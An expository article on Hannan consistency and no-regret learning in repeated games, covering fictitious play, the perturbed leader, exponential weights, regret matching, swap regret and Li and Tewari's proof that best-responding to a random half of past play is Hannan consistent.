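# Hannan consistency of sampling-based learning rules, and whether it carries over to AI agents that learn from samples of each other's past play

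## What is Hannan consistency?

Hannan consistency is a property of some rules for playing a repeated game. In the long run, a player who follows a Hannan consistent rule earns at least as much per round as the best single action would have earned against the moves the other players actually made, whatever those moves were. The name comes from James Hannan, a statistician at Michigan State University who worked on repeated games in the 1950s. Economists and computer scientists also call the property "universal consistency" and call rules that have it "no-regret" rules. It is central to online learning, the branch of computer science about making a series of decisions while the results come in.

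### A matching game

Two players play a game for many rounds. In each round, the learner (the player whose rule is under study) and the opponent each pick Left or Right at the same time. The learner gets 1 if the picks match and 0 if they differ. "Opponent" means any other player, hostile or not, and the opponent's own payoffs don't matter here. After each round, both players see both picks. The history is the list of all picks so far, and a learning rule uses the history, possibly along with random numbers, to choose the next pick. *Sampled Fictitious Play is Hannan Consistent* (Li and Tewari, 2017) uses the same setup for any number of players and actions, with bounded payoffs.

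A learner who chooses actions at random plays a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. If the opponent plays Left with probability q, the learner earns q on average by playing Left and 1 − q by playing Right. The best response is the action with the highest average payoff against the opponent's play, so it is Left when q is above one half and Right when q is below. When q is exactly one half, both actions earn the same on average.

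### Regret and the definition

Suppose that over ten rounds the opponent picked Left seven times and Right three times, and the learner matched five times, earning 5. Playing Left in every round would have earned 7, and playing Right in every round would have earned 3. The learner's regret is 7 − 5 = 2, or 0.2 per round.

In symbols, write $a_t$ for the learner's action in round t, $b_t$ for the opponent's, and $u(a,b)$ for the learner's payoff. Regret after T rounds is

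$$R_T=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a,b_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,b_t).$$

The full name of this quantity is external regret. Both sums use the same opponent moves $b_t$, so the comparison changes only the learner's actions. Allowing a fixed mixed strategy as the benchmark would not change the regret, because a fixed mixture earns a weighted average of what the single actions earn, which cannot exceed what the best one earns.

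A rule is Hannan consistent if, against every opponent,

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac{R_T}{T}\le 0\quad\text{with probability one.}$$

The limit superior is the highest level to which the average regret keeps returning, however late one starts to look. The probability is over the learner's own random draws, as the standard textbook, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006), makes explicit. The textbook writes the condition with an equals sign, but Li and Tewari's inequality seems better because regret can be negative, and a learner that beats every fixed action should not fail the test. *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018), a paper on game-playing search, also uses a weaker version, in which a rule is ε-Hannan consistent if its average regret ends up no higher than some small ε.

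Why divide by T, and not ask for the total regret to vanish? Let the opponent flip a fair coin every round. Every learner then expects to earn T/2, however clever the rule. But by luck one side will have come up more often than the other, and the best fixed action in hindsight gets the benefit of that luck, which comes to about 0.4√T matches. After 10,000 rounds that is some 40 matches of regret that nobody could have avoided, or 0.004 per round. The total grows without limit while the average goes to zero, so the average is the thing to ask about. (The definition says nothing about how fast the average must fall. A rule could be Hannan consistent and still do badly for the first million rounds.)

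At any point in the matching game, one of the two actions would have matched the opponent in at least half of the rounds so far. A Hannan consistent learner therefore averages at least 1/2 in the long run against any opponent, even one whose only aim is to avoid a match. If the opponent plays Left in 70 percent of rounds, the learner averages at least 0.7 in the long run, without knowing of the bias in advance.

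Now suppose the opponent alternates strictly between Left and Right. A player who spots the pattern gets 1 in every round. Either fixed action averages 1/2, so a learner who never spots the pattern and averages 1/2 has no regret, because regret is measured only against the best fixed action. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, describes no regret as in a sense a lower bound on rationality. A player who best-responds correctly in every round satisfies it, and so do many much less capable players.

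### Opponents who react and opponents who do not

"Against every opponent" covers two kinds of opponent. An oblivious opponent's moves do not depend on what the learner does, so one can treat the whole sequence $b_1, b_2, \dots$ as fixed before play starts. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give weather forecasting as a realistic example, since a forecast does not change the weather. An adaptive opponent's moves may depend on the learner's earlier moves, so $b_t$ is a function of $a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}$. Their example is the stock market, and another is any game against somebody who tries to predict the learner.

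Even an adaptive opponent does not see the learner's current pick before moving. If it did, it could win every round of the matching game by choosing the other side.

For a large class of rules, adaptive opponents are not much harder to handle than fixed sequences in terms of regret. Under these rules, the learner's probabilities in each round depend only on the opponent's past moves, not on the learner's own past picks, and the learner draws fresh random numbers every round. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that a bound on such a rule's expected regret against every fixed sequence carries over to adaptive opponents. The learner's past picks reveal only the results of old random draws. The probabilities for the next round depend on the opponent's own past moves, which it already knows, so reacting to the picks gives it no advantage.

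The carried-over bound needs an allowance for luck because it applies to the payoff the learner actually got, not an average over possible draws. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound holds with probability 1 − δ if the allowance is $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln(1/\delta)}$. For 10,000 rounds and 99 percent confidence, this is about 152, or 0.015 per round. The allowance per round also goes to zero as T grows.

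The result is about regret as defined above, which holds the opponent's moves fixed. An adaptive opponent might have moved differently if the learner had played Left throughout, and accounting for that requires a different measure, policy regret.

### Fictitious play, and how it fails

An obvious rule for the learner is to look at everything the opponent has done so far and best-respond to it. Game theorists call this fictitious play, and in online learning its name is follow the leader. In round t the learner picks an action that maximises

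$$\sum_{\tau=1}^{t-1}u(a,b_\tau),$$

the total that the action would have earned to date. In the matching game this means picking whichever side the opponent has picked more often.

Hartline notes that follow the leader is optimal if the payoffs in each round are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. The rule can do badly when past play is a poor predictor of the next move, and in the worst case past play is as misleading as possible.

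Suppose the opponent opens with a third move that pays 1/2 to Left and nothing to Right, then alternates between the other two moves. Left therefore starts half a point ahead, and play runs as follows.

| Round | Totals before the round (Left, Right) | Fictitious play picks | Payoffs this round (Left, Right) | Learner earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0, 0 | either | ½, 0 | ½ at most |
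| 2 | ½, 0 | Left | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 3 | ½, 1 | Right | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1½, 1 | Left | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1½, 2 | Right | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2½, 2 | Left | 0, 1 | 0 |

The side that has just scored always leads by half a point and always scores nothing in the next round, so the learner scores nothing after the opening round. After T rounds, the better of the two fixed actions has scored exactly T/2. Regret is therefore at least (T − 1)/2, and the average regret tends to 1/2. More data does not help, because the lead keeps switching between the two sides.

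Starting one side half a point ahead removes ties, which shows that the failure is not an accident of tie-breaking. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give a version of this sequence in which the two actions are level after every odd round, so fictitious play's loss depends on how it breaks ties. If ties always go to one of the actions, the learner fails every time, and if they always go to the other, the regret disappears. With plain alternation in the matching game and a coin flip at each tie, the learner averages 1/4, compared with the benchmark's 1/2.

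Such a sequence can arise without either player trying to exploit the other. Suppose that both players want to match and both use fictitious play, but the learner starts with a half-point lean towards Left and the other player with a half-point lean towards Right. They miss each other in the first round. Each then sees that the other side is ahead, so both switch and miss again. This repeats forever, so they earn nothing despite their identical interests, and each faces exactly the alternating sequence that fictitious play cannot handle. *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* (Berger, 2005) points to this simultaneous switching as the reason the rule is hard to analyse when both players update together.

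### Why the learner needs randomness

Every rule without randomness has a trap of its own, even a rule that notices the alternation and avoids this trap. The proof takes only a few lines.

No deterministic rule for the matching game is Hannan consistent. The rule's first pick is known in advance, so the opponent can play the opposite side. The history after that round determines the rule's second pick, so the opponent can play the opposite side again, and so on. The learner then gets 0 in every round. In each round, exactly one of the two sides would have given 1, so over T rounds the totals from always playing Left and always playing Right add up to T, and the larger is at least T/2. The average regret is therefore at least 1/2 for every T.

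Hartline gives the argument for any number of actions. In each round, the chosen action has payoff 0 and all the others have payoff 1. With N actions, the total payoffs over T rounds add up to (N − 1)T, so the best action earns at least (N − 1)T/N. The learner earns 0, so its average regret is at least (N − 1)/N, which is 0.9 for ten actions and grows with N.

The proof applies to any deterministic rule, however simple or complex, including fictitious play, a rule that detects patterns, and a large neural network that always outputs its top choice. It also doesn't require an adaptive opponent. Because the rule is deterministic, the whole sequence that defeats it can be computed before the first round and then played as written, which makes the opponent oblivious in the formal sense. How much this matters in practice depends on what the learner faces. The weather will hardly ever follow the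 one sequence that defeats a given forecaster, but an opponent who can model the learner may find that sequence quickly.

The construction fails if the learner randomizes, because the opponent can no longer compute the next pick. A learner who flips a fair coin in every round of the matching game expects to earn T/2 against any opponent. But coin-flipping isn't Hannan consistent. Against an opponent who always picks Left, it averages 1/2 while the fixed action Left earns 1, so the average regret is 1/2 again. A Hannan consistent rule has to follow the record closely enough to profit from a lasting bias, yet remain unpredictable when the record is nearly balanced. Several modified versions of fictitious play do both.

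### Where the idea came from

George W. Brown originally proposed fictitious play in a 1949 report for the RAND Corporation as a way to calculate the value of a zero-sum game, in which each player's gain is the other's loss. The value is the average payoff that the first player can guarantee and that the second can keep the first from exceeding. Berger points out that the players in Brown's version updated in turn; the simultaneous version became standard later. Robinson (1951) proved Brown's conjecture for both versions in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*. If both players keep best-responding to each other's past play, the best payoff available to each against the other's average play approaches the value of the game.

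Robinson's theorem applies to zero-sum games in which both players use fictitious play, and it does not guarantee good play. Hannan consistency concerns a single player, in any game with finitely many actions and bounded payoffs, whose opponents may follow any rule or none. Fictitious play converges under Robinson's conditions but is not Hannan consistent. Outside zero-sum games, it may not even converge. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley published a game with three actions per player in which the frequencies of the players' actions never converge.

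Hannan's 1957 paper makes a small change to fictitious play by adding random perturbations to the running totals before picking the leader. In *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010), Hannan recalled serving as an army meteorologist during the war, when forecasters searched old records for days that resembled the current one and predicted whatever had usually come next. He agreed when the interviewers asked whether this was something like play against the past.

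David Blackwell reached a related result by a different method at about the same time. In *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, Blackwell (1956) studied games whose payoffs are lists of numbers, and the theory of approachability that grew out of this work also yields rules with vanishing regret. Hannan did not see this application at first, and Blackwell recognised it only later. Few people outside Hannan's circle of students knew the details of his 1957 paper, partly because of its cryptic style, according to Gilliland and Ramamoorthi. Computer scientists working on online learning rediscovered the results in the 1990s. The term "Hannan consistency" may not have appeared in print until 2001, in a paper by the game theorists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell.

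### The practical question

Software now makes many of the decisions that this theory describes. Hartline mentions sellers on Airbnb, eBay, Amazon and Google Ads, who all use algorithms to choose their next move from past actions and payoffs. AI agents that interact repeatedly are in much the same position as the learner in the matching game, except that they often learn from samples of stored play instead of the complete record, and the other agents whose play is stored are learning too.

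Li and Tewari proved that best-responding to a fresh random half of past play is Hannan consistent, although best-responding to all of it is not. Does an AI agent that learns from samples meet the conditions of their theorem? If it does, how useful is it to match the best fixed action against opponents who would have behaved differently had the agent played that action all along?

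## Which learning rules have it?

Fictitious play fails because even the smallest lead in past payoff fully determines the learner's choice. The known fixes add randomness so that small leads have little effect while large ones still decide the choice. Below, $U_t(a)$ is the total payoff that action $a$ would have earned over the first $t$ rounds, $N$ is the number of actions, and payoffs lie between 0 and $h$.

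### The perturbed leader

A learner following "be the leader" sees each round's payoffs before choosing and picks the action with the highest total, counting that round. Nobody can play this rule, but it never does worse than the best fixed action. Let $L_t$ be the leading action's total after $t$ rounds. The action that leads after round $t$ had a total of at most $L_{t-1}$ before the round, so it earns at least $L_t-L_{t-1}$ during it. Summing over $T$ rounds gives at least $L_T$, which is what the best fixed action earned. In the half-point sequence that defeats fictitious play, "be the leader" earns 1 in every round after the first, while "follow the leader" earns 0.

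The two rules differ only in rounds where the leader changes, so follow the leader has regret of at most h times the number of changes. Kalai and Vempala (2005) build an analysis of Hannan's approach on this bound in *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems*. Fictitious play therefore has low regret as long as it switches rarely, as Fudenberg and Levine (1995) also observe in *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play*. Adding noise makes switches rare against every sequence.

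The learner gives each action a random head start before play begins. In Hartline's version, the learner repeatedly flips a coin for each action, with a small probability ε of heads, and the head start is h times the number of tails before the first heads. The action that leads before a given round must have had a head start large enough to put it in front. Because the flips are independent, there was at least one further tail with probability 1 − ε, and the lead is then at least h. One round cannot overturn a lead of that size, so the leader changes in any given round with probability at most ε. Over T rounds, the learner loses at most εhT on average from these changes.

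The noise has a price of its own, because a lucky head start can put a worse action in front. That can cost as much as the largest head start, which averages at most h(1 + ln N)/ε. Together,

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\le \varepsilon hT+\frac{h(1+\ln N)}{\varepsilon}.$$

A small ε makes the head starts large, so play is steadier but responds more slowly to an action that really is better. Setting $\varepsilon=\sqrt{(1+\ln N)/T}$ balances the two terms and gives an average regret of at most $2h\sqrt{(1+\ln N)/T}$. With two actions, payoffs of 0 or 1 and 10,000 rounds, the head starts average about 76 points, so a half-point lead hardly affects which action is chosen.

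A head start drawn once works only against an oblivious opponent. An adaptive one could work out the head starts from the learner's picks and exploit them, so Kalai and Vempala have the learner draw fresh noise every round. Against a fixed sequence, this gives the same expected payoff as drawing the noise once, since the expected payoff in a round depends only on how that round's noise is distributed. Their "lazy" variant reuses noise and recomputes the leader only about √T times in T rounds, but it doesn't protect against adaptive opponents.

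The value of ε above depends on T, whereas Hannan consistency is about play that never ends. Hannan's own solution was to let the noise grow in proportion to √t, and Kalai and Vempala give a short proof that the expected average regret then falls like 1/√T at every T. (Getting from expected regret to "with probability one" takes one more step. In the allowance for luck from the previous section, set the chance of failure δ to 1/T². The allowance per round becomes $\sqrt{(\ln T)/T}$, which still vanishes, and the chances of failure have a finite sum, so with probability one the bound fails only finitely often.)

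One practical advantage of the perturbed leader is that the learner needs only a program that finds a best response. Kalai and Vempala give the example of choosing a route through a road network every day. The number of routes can be exponential in the size of the network, but the learner can add noise to each road's total travel time and run an ordinary shortest-path program. Sampled fictitious play has the same advantage and belongs to the same family, because leaving out random rounds also perturbs the totals.

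### Smooth fictitious play and exponential weights

A learner can also skip the noise and compute the probabilities directly. In the rule that Fudenberg and Levine studied, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its average payoff against the opponent's past moves:

$$p_{t+1}(a)=\frac{e^{\beta U_t(a)/t}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta U_t(a')/t}}.$$

When β = 0, the learner picks uniformly at random, and as β grows, the rule approaches fictitious play. The rule is the best-known case of smooth fictitious play, in which the learner maximises average past payoff plus a small bonus for spreading probability over several actions.

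For any fixed β the rule is only nearly Hannan consistent, because it keeps giving inferior actions some probability. In *Consistency of vanishingly smooth fictitious play*, Faure and Benaïm (2011) let β grow over time and proved that the rule becomes fully Hannan consistent if β tends to infinity no faster than $t^{\nu}$ for some ν below 1. With β = t it can fail, as it does on the half-point sequence. The exponent is then the total payoff, so a lead of half a point gives the leading side a probability of about 0.62, however long the record. The leading side always scores zero in the next round, so the learner averages 0.38, while either fixed action averages 0.5.

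Exponential weights expresses the same idea in terms of total payoffs. Each action has a weight of $(1+\varepsilon)^{U_t(a)/h}$, and the learner picks actions with probability proportional to their weights. If ε = 1 and payoffs are 0 or 1, every success doubles an action's weight. With only two actions, one with three successes and the other with one, the weights are 8 and 2, so the learner picks them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2.

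The proof tracks the sum of all the weights. If the learner's expected payoff in a round is g, the sum grows in that round by a factor of at most 1 + εg/h. (This uses the inequality $(1+\varepsilon)^x\le 1+\varepsilon x$ for x between 0 and 1.) The sum starts at N, and it ends no lower than the weight of the best action, $(1+\varepsilon)^{L_T/h}$. So the weights can only grow large if the learner has been earning well. Writing G for the learner's expected total and taking logarithms,

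$$\frac{L_T}{h}\ln(1+\varepsilon)\le \ln N+\frac{\varepsilon G}{h},\qquad\text{hence}\qquad G\ge(1-\varepsilon)L_T-\frac{h}{\varepsilon}\ln N.$$

Since $L_T$ is at most hT, choosing $\varepsilon=\sqrt{(\ln N)/T}$ gives the bound that Hartline states:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_T]}{T}\le 2h\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{T}}.$$

Li and Tewari note that no rule can improve on the order of this bound. The bound depends on the number of actions only through its logarithm, so it grows slowly as actions are added. The choice of ε also meets Faure and Benaïm's condition. A learner who does not know T can let ε shrink like 1/√t, which makes β grow like √t.

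The perturbed leader and smooth fictitious play are closely related. Hartline points out that exponential weights is a perturbed leader rule with noise from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided. More generally, *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) recounts Hofbauer and Sandholm's theorem that adding well-behaved noise to the payoffs always has the same effect as adding some bonus for spreading probability.

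### Regret matching

The economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell found a rule with nothing to tune. In 2000, Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, proposed choosing each action with probability proportional to its positive regret. Let $R_t(a)$ be $U_t(a)$ minus what the learner has actually earned, and let $[x]^+$ mean x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

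$$p_{t+1}(a)=\frac{[R_t(a)]^+}{\sum_{a'}[R_t(a')]^+}.$$

Smooth fictitious play gives every action some probability and puts most of it on the best one. Regret matching gives probability to exactly those actions with positive regret, meaning those that would have earned more than the learner did. If there are none, the learner may play any action.

For example, a learner whose regrets for three actions are 2, 1 and 0 plays them with probabilities 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Suppose the actions pay 0, 1 and 1 in the next round. If the learner draws the first action, it earns 0, the regrets become 2, 2 and 1, and the new probabilities are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. If it draws the second, it earns 1, the regrets become 1, 1 and 0, and the first two actions each have probability 1/2.

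Why does this keep regret small? Treat the positive regrets as the coordinates of a vector, here (2, 1, 0). The learner expected to earn 1/3 in that round, so the regrets change on average by −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3. Multiply these changes by 2, 1 and 0 and add up, and the result is zero. That holds for any payoffs at all:

$$\sum_a[R_t(a)]^+\Big(u(a,b)-\sum_{a'}p_{t+1}(a')\,u(a',b)\Big)=0,$$

because the probabilities are proportional to the positive regrets. In geometric terms, the expected change is at right angles to the current vector, whatever the opponent does. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length then grows on average by at most the squared length of the change, which is at most N if payoffs lie between 0 and 1. In the example the squared length starts at 5 and averages 6⅔ after the round, within the permitted 8. After T rounds the expected squared length is at most NT, and no single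 regret can exceed the length of the vector, so expected regret is at most √(NT). *Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation* (2014) sets out a proof along these lines.

This is a special case of Blackwell's approachability theorem. A player receives a vector of payoffs each round and wants the average vector to approach some closed convex set. The player can guarantee this if and only if, for every half-space that contains the set, some mixed strategy keeps the expected payoff inside that half-space against every move of the opponent. In regret matching, the vector lists the player's regrets, and the target is the set of vectors with no positive entry.

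The table compares the bounds for payoffs between 0 and 1 and 10,000 rounds.

| Rule | Bound on expected average regret | With 2 actions | With 1,000 actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perturbed leader | $2\sqrt{(1+\ln N)/T}$ | 0.026 | 0.056 |
| Exponential weights | $2\sqrt{(\ln N)/T}$ | 0.017 | 0.053 |
| Regret matching | $\sqrt{N/T}$ | 0.014 | 0.32 |

Worst-case guarantees are a bad guide to which rule to use. Regret matching has a poor guarantee when there are many actions, and the theoretical rate of a variant, regret matching+, is no better. Yet *Conic Blackwell Algorithm* (2021) reports that regret matching+ performs extremely well at solving zero-sum games. The variant resets negative regrets to zero every round, so an action that did badly early on doesn't have to make up for those losses before the learner tries it again.

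### When every player uses such a rule

The results so far concern one learner against arbitrary opponents. If all the players have vanishing average regret, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are the distributions of joint play in which no player could gain by switching to one fixed action throughout. The error is no larger than the largest average regret, but the frequencies need not settle on any one equilibrium in the set.

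In two-player zero-sum games the conclusion is stronger. Suppose the learner's average payoff is $g$, and the players' average regrets are $r_1$ and $r_2$. No fixed action would have earned the learner more than $g+r_1$ against the opponent's average play, and no fixed action by the opponent would have held the learner below $g-r_2$ against the learner's average play. So if both players use their average strategies, neither can gain more than $r_1+r_2$ by switching. As the regrets vanish, these strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. *Sampling Equilibria* (2022) presents both results as classical. Because of them, programs for solving zero-sum games often run two low-regret rules against each other.

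Outside zero-sum games, a coarse correlated equilibrium can be strange. Hartline's example is rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores −6 for both players. If the players alternate between (Scissors, Paper) and (Paper, Scissors), each averages 0. A player who switched to Rock for good would also average 0, and one who always played Paper or Scissors would do much worse because of the ties, so neither player has any regret. Yet the first player loses every time it plays Paper, and would have won all of those rounds with Rock.

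### Swap regret

Swap regret catches this mistake. It is the most that the learner could have gained by replacing each action, wherever it was played, with a chosen substitute:

$$\max_f\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(f(a_t),b_t)-u(a_t,b_t)\big],$$

where f assigns a substitute to every action. In the example, replacing Paper with Rock and leaving Scissors alone raises the average from 0 to 1, so swap regret is 1 per round although external regret is zero. Sending every action to the same substitute is one of the permitted choices of f, so low swap regret implies low external regret.

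If every player's average swap regret vanishes, joint play approaches the smaller set of correlated equilibria. One can picture a mediator who draws a combination of actions and privately tells each player its part. In a correlated equilibrium, no player gains by disobeying after hearing the recommendation. In a coarse one, a player may only choose between always obeying and ignoring the mediator altogether. (Low swap regret also limits how far another player can exploit the learner.)

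Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a way to turn any rule with low external regret into one with low swap regret, and Hartline describes the method. The learner runs N copies of the rule, one for each action, and each copy recommends a mixed strategy. The learner then finds probabilities p such that, if it picks a copy according to p and follows that copy's recommendation, it plays each action a with probability p(a). Such probabilities always exist because they are the stationary distribution of a Markov chain. Copy a then receives the round's payoffs multiplied by p(a).

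In effect, copy $a$ handles the rounds in which the learner plays $a$. Its external regret limits what the learner could have gained by replacing $a$ with any one other action in those rounds, so summing over the copies limits the swap regret. If the copies use suitable rules, the average swap regret is at most $2h\sqrt{(N\ln N)/T}$. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (2023) gives a newer construction that removes the conversion's dependence on the number of actions. Both constructions need some care with a perturbed leader or a sampling rule, which picks an action without computing the probability of each choice. Li and Tewari suggest estimating these probabilities by drawing many independent samples in each round, but they call the result cumbersome.

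The main theorem of Hart and Mas-Colell uses a rule that needs less computation. Each player looks at the last action it played and calculates how much it would have gained by playing each alternative whenever it played that action in the past. It switches with probabilities proportional to those gains, and otherwise repeats the action. If all players do this, joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. Without some chance of repeating the action, two players who want to match but start with different actions could keep switching past each other forever, much as two players using fictitious play do. Hart and Mas-Colell gave this procedure the same name, "regret-matching", as the simpler rule above, but it lacks that rule's guarantee, because opponents who know that a lone player is using it could keep the player's regrets positive.

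### What low regret does not settle

All of these convergence results concern averages over the whole history, and the play itself may never settle down. In the rock-paper-scissors game above, two players who each best-respond to the other's last move can cycle through the same six combinations forever, while the frequencies of those combinations converge to a correlated equilibrium.

Smoother rules do not fix this. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a continuous-time form of smooth fictitious play in zero-sum games that have an equilibrium in which every action gets positive probability. The matching game is one of these if the opponent wants to mismatch. From almost every starting point, the players' strategies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. A measure of the players' distance from equilibrium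 stays constant, so they circle the equilibrium without approaching it. Yet their average regret falls like 1/t, faster than the 1/√t that a learner can guarantee in discrete rounds, so rapidly vanishing regret is not evidence that behaviour is stabilising. For a broad class of such rules, *Survival of the strictest* (2021) finds that the only stable Nash equilibria are strict ones, in which every player would lose by changing its action, so equilibria that require mixing are unstable.

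Low regret also doesn't mean that the players do well. Suppose two players each earn 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. If both flip fair coins, each averages 1/2 and neither has regret in the long run, although they could earn twice as much by agreeing on a side. In some classes of games, every coarse correlated equilibrium comes within a constant factor of the best possible total payoff, but no such bound holds in general.

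The set of coarse correlated equilibria even includes play that no sensible player would choose. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (2012) that it can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, meaning actions that do worse than some alternative whatever the others do. It's easy to construct a case. Add to the game in which both players want to match a second version of Left and a second version of Right, each of which counts as the same side but always pays 0.1 less. Let both players alternate in step between the inferior Left and the inferior Right. They earn 0.9 in every round. Any fixed action would match only half the time and average at most 0.5, so neither player has regret, although both choose a dominated action every time. (Swap regret would expose it at once.)

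*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) proves that such play can arise quickly from learning. Even in some games where the constant-factor limit applies, certain no-regret rules make joint play converge at a rate of 1/T while every player uses a strictly dominated action in every round. But the proof selects these rules adversarially, so I doubt the result should worry anyone who uses a standard rule.

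*Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) studies mean-based learners, which almost never play an action whose past total is clearly behind the best. Exponential weights and the perturbed leader are both mean-based. When such learners play each other and their joint play converges, the limit contains no action that is even weakly dominated against the moves the other player still makes. In the matching example, the inferior Left falls another 0.1 behind the ordinary Left in every round, so a mean-based learner soon drops it.

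## Why does best-responding to a random sample of the past work?

In the matching game, if a learner using fictitious play flips a coin at ties, its expected regret is exactly half a point for each time the counts of the opponent's two actions become equal again, plus another half-point if they end unequal. *Strategies in Repeated Games* (Li, 2008) takes this formula from work by Dennis Gilliland and Inha Jung. The counts become equal again only a few times if the opponent flips a biased coin, but every second round if the opponent alternates.

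The learner therefore needs protection only when the record is close to evenly balanced. Sampling the record at random provides this protection because a sample usually favours one side even when the full record is balanced, and no opponent can tell in advance which side that will be.

### The rule

In Li and Tewari's rule, the learner flips a fair coin for each past round, keeps the rounds that come up heads, and best-responds to the opponents' moves in those rounds. If several actions tie, it picks one at random, and if no round comes up heads, all actions tie. Before the next round, it discards the sample and flips again for every past round.

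On the half-point sequence, fictitious play earns nothing after the opening round. After about 100 rounds, one side leads by half a point in the full record. In a random half of those rounds, the gap between the sides is typically about five points, in either direction, so the half-point lead has little effect on which side the learner picks. It picks the leading side, which loses the next round, with probability 0.52, and so expects to earn 0.48. After 10,000 rounds, the probability is 0.502 and the expected payoff is 0.498. The shortfalls from 0.5 add up to about 0.4√T over T rounds, an average of 0.004 per round over the first 10,000 rounds.

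The learner still responds to a lasting bias in the opponent's play. If the opponent has picked Left in 70 of 100 rounds, the sample contains about 35 Lefts and 15 Rights. That lead of 20 is four times the gap that random sampling typically produces, so the learner picks Left almost every time.

### Sampling as noise

A line of algebra shows that this rule is a perturbed leader. Let $\varepsilon_\tau$ be +1 if round τ is in the sample and −1 if it is not. Then $(1+\varepsilon_\tau)/2$ is 1 for sampled rounds and 0 for the rest, so an action's total over the sample $S_t$ is

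$$\sum_{\tau\in S_t}u(a,b_\tau)=\frac12\Big(\sum_{\tau=1}^{t-1}u(a,b_\tau)+\sum_{\tau=1}^{t-1}\varepsilon_\tau\,u(a,b_\tau)\Big).$$

The first sum on the right is the total that fictitious play maximises. The second is noise, made of the same payoffs with random signs. The factor of one half doesn't affect which action scores highest.

Let $d_\tau=u(i,b_\tau)-u(j,b_\tau)$ be the difference between the payoffs of actions i and j in round τ. The true lead of i over j is the sum of the $d_\tau$, and sampling adds noise to this lead with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sum d_\tau^2}$. If the two actions differ by one point in n rounds, the noise is about √n, while a lasting advantage grows in proportion to n. The noise can therefore hide a small lead but not a lasting one.

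Hannan had to choose noise that grows like √t, and the right amount depends on the scale of the payoffs. Sampling needs no such choice because its noise grows in proportion to the payoffs. Rounds in which two actions give the same payoff also add no noise to the comparison between them. *Follow the leader with Dropout perturbations* (Warmuth, 2015) likewise notes that multiplicative noise, unlike additive noise, needs no tuning.

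### From regret to changes of leader

The theorem has to hold for every sequence of payoffs, not just for convenient ones. Suppose to begin with that the opponent is oblivious. As with the perturbed leader, the learner's expected payoff would then be the same if it flipped one coin for each round and kept the result for good. (Li and Tewari use this only as a device in the proof, because a learner who really reused its flips would lose the guarantee against adaptive opponents.)

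If the learner keeps the flips, it is in effect using fictitious play in an altered game, where each round's coin flip either doubles that round's payoffs or sets them to zero. Each action's expected total payoff stays the same. The learner's does too, because its choice in each round depends only on the flips for earlier rounds.

The "be the leader" argument applies to the altered game. The learner loses ground only in rounds where the sampled leader changes, and then by at most twice the difference between what the old leader and the new one pay in that round. Li and Tewari add up these losses over all pairs of actions:

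$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\le 2N^2\max_{i,j}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|d_t|\;P(\text{the sampled lead passes from }i\text{ to }j\text{ in round }t).$$

What remains is to show that the lead rarely passes between two actions when the difference $d_t$ is large.

### Why the leader rarely changes

The lead can pass from action i to action j in round t only if i is level or ahead before the round and level or behind after it. In the altered game, one round changes i's lead over j by at most $2|d_t|$, so after the round that lead must be between $-2|d_t|$ and 0. The only random part of the lead is the signed sum $\varepsilon_1d_1+\dots+\varepsilon_td_t$. A switch therefore requires this sum to fall in a particular interval of length $2|d_t|$, and past payoffs determine where that interval is.

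How likely is that? If every difference is 1 or −1, the signed sum of 100 of them typically lies about 10 away from zero, and even its likeliest value has a probability of only 0.08. Paul Erdős proved a general version in 1945, sharpening a result of Littlewood and Offord. Take n numbers, each at least 1 in size, and give each a random sign. The probability that their sum lands in any given interval of radius Δ is at most

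$$\frac{C\,(\lfloor\Delta\rfloor+1)}{\sqrt n},\qquad C=\frac{2\sqrt2\,e}{\pi}\approx 2.45,$$

with the constant that Li and Tewari work out.

Because the signs are random, we can assume all the numbers are positive. Turning a minus into a plus then raises the sum by at least 2. So if two different sign patterns have sums less than 2 apart, we can't get one from the other just by turning minuses into pluses. By a theorem of Emanuel Sperner, a collection in which this holds for every pair contains at most as many patterns as the largest binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{k}$, which is about 0.8/√n of all $2^n$ patterns.

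Li and Tewari's proof of Hannan consistency relies on anti-concentration, which means that a sum of many random terms is unlikely to fall in any one small interval. Many other proofs rely on concentration, the tendency of such a sum to stay close to its expected value.

If payoff differences were always −1, 0 or 1, the proof would be nearly complete. The nth round in which the payoffs of i and j differ would add at most a constant times 1/√n to the bound, and these terms sum to at most order √T.

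### Differences of every size

The simple argument fails when payoffs can differ by any amount. A long run of tiny differences produces little noise, so a single large difference afterwards could easily change the leader. Li and Tewari deal with this by grouping the rounds by the size of $|d_t|$ and comparing each round only with others where $|d_t|$ is similar. For a million rounds, there are six groups, with boundaries at 0.001, 0.032, 0.18, 0.42 and 0.65.

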